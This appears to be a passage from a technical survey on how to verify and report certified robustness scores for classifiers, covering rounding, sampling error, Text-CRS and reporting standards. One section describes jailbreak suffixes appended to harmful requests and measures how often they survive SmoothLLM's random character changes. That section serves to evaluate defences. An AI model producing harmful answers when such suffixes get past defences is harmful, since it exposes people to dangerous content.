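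One remedy for rounding error is rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Rounding affects random smoothing and voting less because their certificates depend on counts of labels, however each label was computed.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

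Some verifiers write out a proof that a separate program can check. For a branching search, the proof could list every branch and the calculation that closed it. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, and nobody has to trust the search. Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach is tied to particular verifiers and can't test most others. RobLight produces no such proof, so its results depend on its code being correct.

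### Errors from random sampling

For certificates based on random copies, the permitted error rate $\alpha$ applies to each input separately. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,000 inputs, the expected number of false certificates is one in the worst case. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is then

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 63.2\%.$$

To be confident in every certificate at once, the evaluator can divide the permitted error by the number of inputs (the Bonferroni correction). For 1000 inputs, the correction keeps the chance of any false certificate to at most 0.1 percent by setting $\alpha = 0.001/1000 = 10^{-6}$ for each input. It works even if the errors are not independent.

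If only the score matters, a smaller adjustment is enough. With at most one false certificate expected among 1,000 independent tests, the chance of more than five is about 0.06 percent. Five false certificates would add half a percentage point to the score, so subtracting that much almost always covers the error.

The adjustment is larger at lower confidence levels. CERT-ED, by Huang and colleagues, certifies each text with 95 percent confidence and uses a film-review test set of 25,000 texts. That confidence level is consistent with up to 1,250 false certificates, which would account for five percentage points of the score. The real number is probably far lower, because the proof assumes the worst possible base classifier.

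Correcting for all 25,000 reviews would require $\alpha = 0.05/25{,}000 = 0.000002$. With CERT-ED's 4,000 copies and a 90 percent deletion rate, a unanimous vote would still certify six word edits. A vote of 3,150 to 850 would certify two edits instead of three. The correction therefore mostly reduces the number of certified edits for texts with closer votes, and using more random copies would make that reduction smaller.

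A small test set also causes error, even for exact verifiers, and using more copies does not reduce it. Lu and colleagues set aside 10 percent of MUTAG for testing, or about 19 molecules. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score from 19 independent inputs is within 31 percentage points of the population value at 95 percent confidence. The inequality does not apply directly to the nodes of one graph, because they share edges and are not independent.

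A verified score of 70 percent on 1,000 independent inputs at $\alpha = 0.001$ would support a claim of about 65 percent for the population, after subtracting 4.3 points for sampling error in the test set and 0.5 points for false certificates.

Choosing settings by their test results adds a further bias. Huang and colleagues highlight whichever of three deletion rates did best on the test set for each task. They also publish the results for all three, so readers can see how much the choice matters. Choosing the rate on separate validation data would avoid this bias.

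### Certificates that cover none of the required edits

A certificate can be correct and still give no useful guarantee against the attacker's edits. The Text-CRS certificate for inserted words, for example, limits both the total distance words move and the total change in their vectors. Huang and colleagues calculated how large both limits would have to be to cover every possible one-word insertion.

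As with deletions, the limit on movement is too small for a text that fills all the available places, because inserting a word at the front shifts all the others. The last word drops out, and Text-CRS treats this as replacing the last word's vector with the new word's.

The limit on vector changes is also too small. The distance between the new word and the one it replaces can be as large as the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary, and Text-CRS reports certified distances shorter than that. This rules out a full guarantee even for a text of one or two words, where the limit on movement is not an obstacle.

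The certificate may still cover some insertions, such as a word near the end that resembles the one it displaces. But the attacker chooses the word and its position, so a budget of one insertion must include every word at every position. One can check any certificate by finding the largest budget $r$ for which it covers the whole perturbation set $B_r(x)$. For a full text under Text-CRS, that budget is zero, so the verified score at one insertion is zero, however high the "certified accuracy" is in Text-CRS's own units.

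### Guarantees that depend on the attacker

The certificates described so far hold for every edit within the budget, but SmoothLLM's guarantee (Robey et al., 2023) also depends on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM defends chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful answers. A common type adds a carefully chosen string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. SmoothLLM randomly alters some characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful.

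Its guarantee assumes that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. Nothing in the method proves this for a given suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two language models with 7 billion parameters each. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

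$$\text{success rate}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3 percent.

They replace the assumption with a weaker one: after at least $k$ changes, the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ is the number of suffix characters that the defence happens to alter, the probability that one copy is safe is at least

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k].$$

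In the example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence alters 24. With $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives $a = 0.929$. A vote over ten copies then blocks the attack with probability above 99.99 percent, compared with the example's target of 95 percent.

This result still depends on $\varepsilon$. An attacker who found a suffix that survived half the alterations would raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, and the same formula would guarantee only about 60 percent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models. They also assume the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the defence's random copies.

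A verified score can also be wrong if $\varepsilon$ is estimated from an average over many prompts, because the formula needs a bound for each suffix. An average success rate of 5 percent could mean that every suffix succeeds on 5 percent of its altered copies, in which case voting almost always blocks the attack. But it could also mean that 5 percent of the suffixes succeed on all of their copies, and voting would never block those.

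Kumarappan and Mehrotra's figure is therefore better read as a forecast for attacks like those they tested than as a verified score. An evaluator who reports such a figure should state the assumption next to it and name the attacks used to estimate $\varepsilon$. CERT-ED's guarantee doesn't depend on such an assumption, but it covers only a few word edits, and a jailbreak suffix can be much longer.

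### What a report has to state

Certified accuracy can mislead when it is reported without the share of inputs left undecided. Ladner and colleagues report both for image classifiers under small pixel changes. On one task, a standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent with 6.58 percent of inputs timed out, and a wider network had 60.28 percent with 14.33 percent timed out. True robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04 and 72.62 percent for the standard network and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for the wider one. Either network could be more robust, even though the standard one has the higher certified accuracy.

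Time-outs also affect attack results. Huang and colleagues stop an attack after 600 seconds and usually count the classifier as having survived. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the time limit inflates it for slow classifiers. Two of the attacks timed out on most attempts against RanMASK, the slower of the two defences in the comparison.

To let others check a verified score, a report should state the following:

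| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Edits | which operations the attacker may use, and where |
| Budget | the global and local limits, and what counts as one edit |
| Label rule | whether the prediction must be correct or only stable, and how ties count |
| Rival classes | whether the proof rules out every other class |
| Undecided inputs | the number of time-outs, abstentions and excluded cases, and the time limit |
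| Confidence | the error rate per input, any correction for many inputs, and the size of the test set |
| Certified model | the original network or a vote, with the noise and number of copies |
| Assumptions | anything the guarantee requires of the attacker beyond the budget |

A report can cover most of this in a sentence or two. For the RS-Del malware detector, it could state that a vote over copies with 99.5 percent of their bytes deleted correctly labels 91 percent of 13,904 test files, with a certificate against any 128 byte insertions, deletions or replacements. It could add that each certificate used 4,000 copies and holds with 95 percent confidence, without correction for the number of files.
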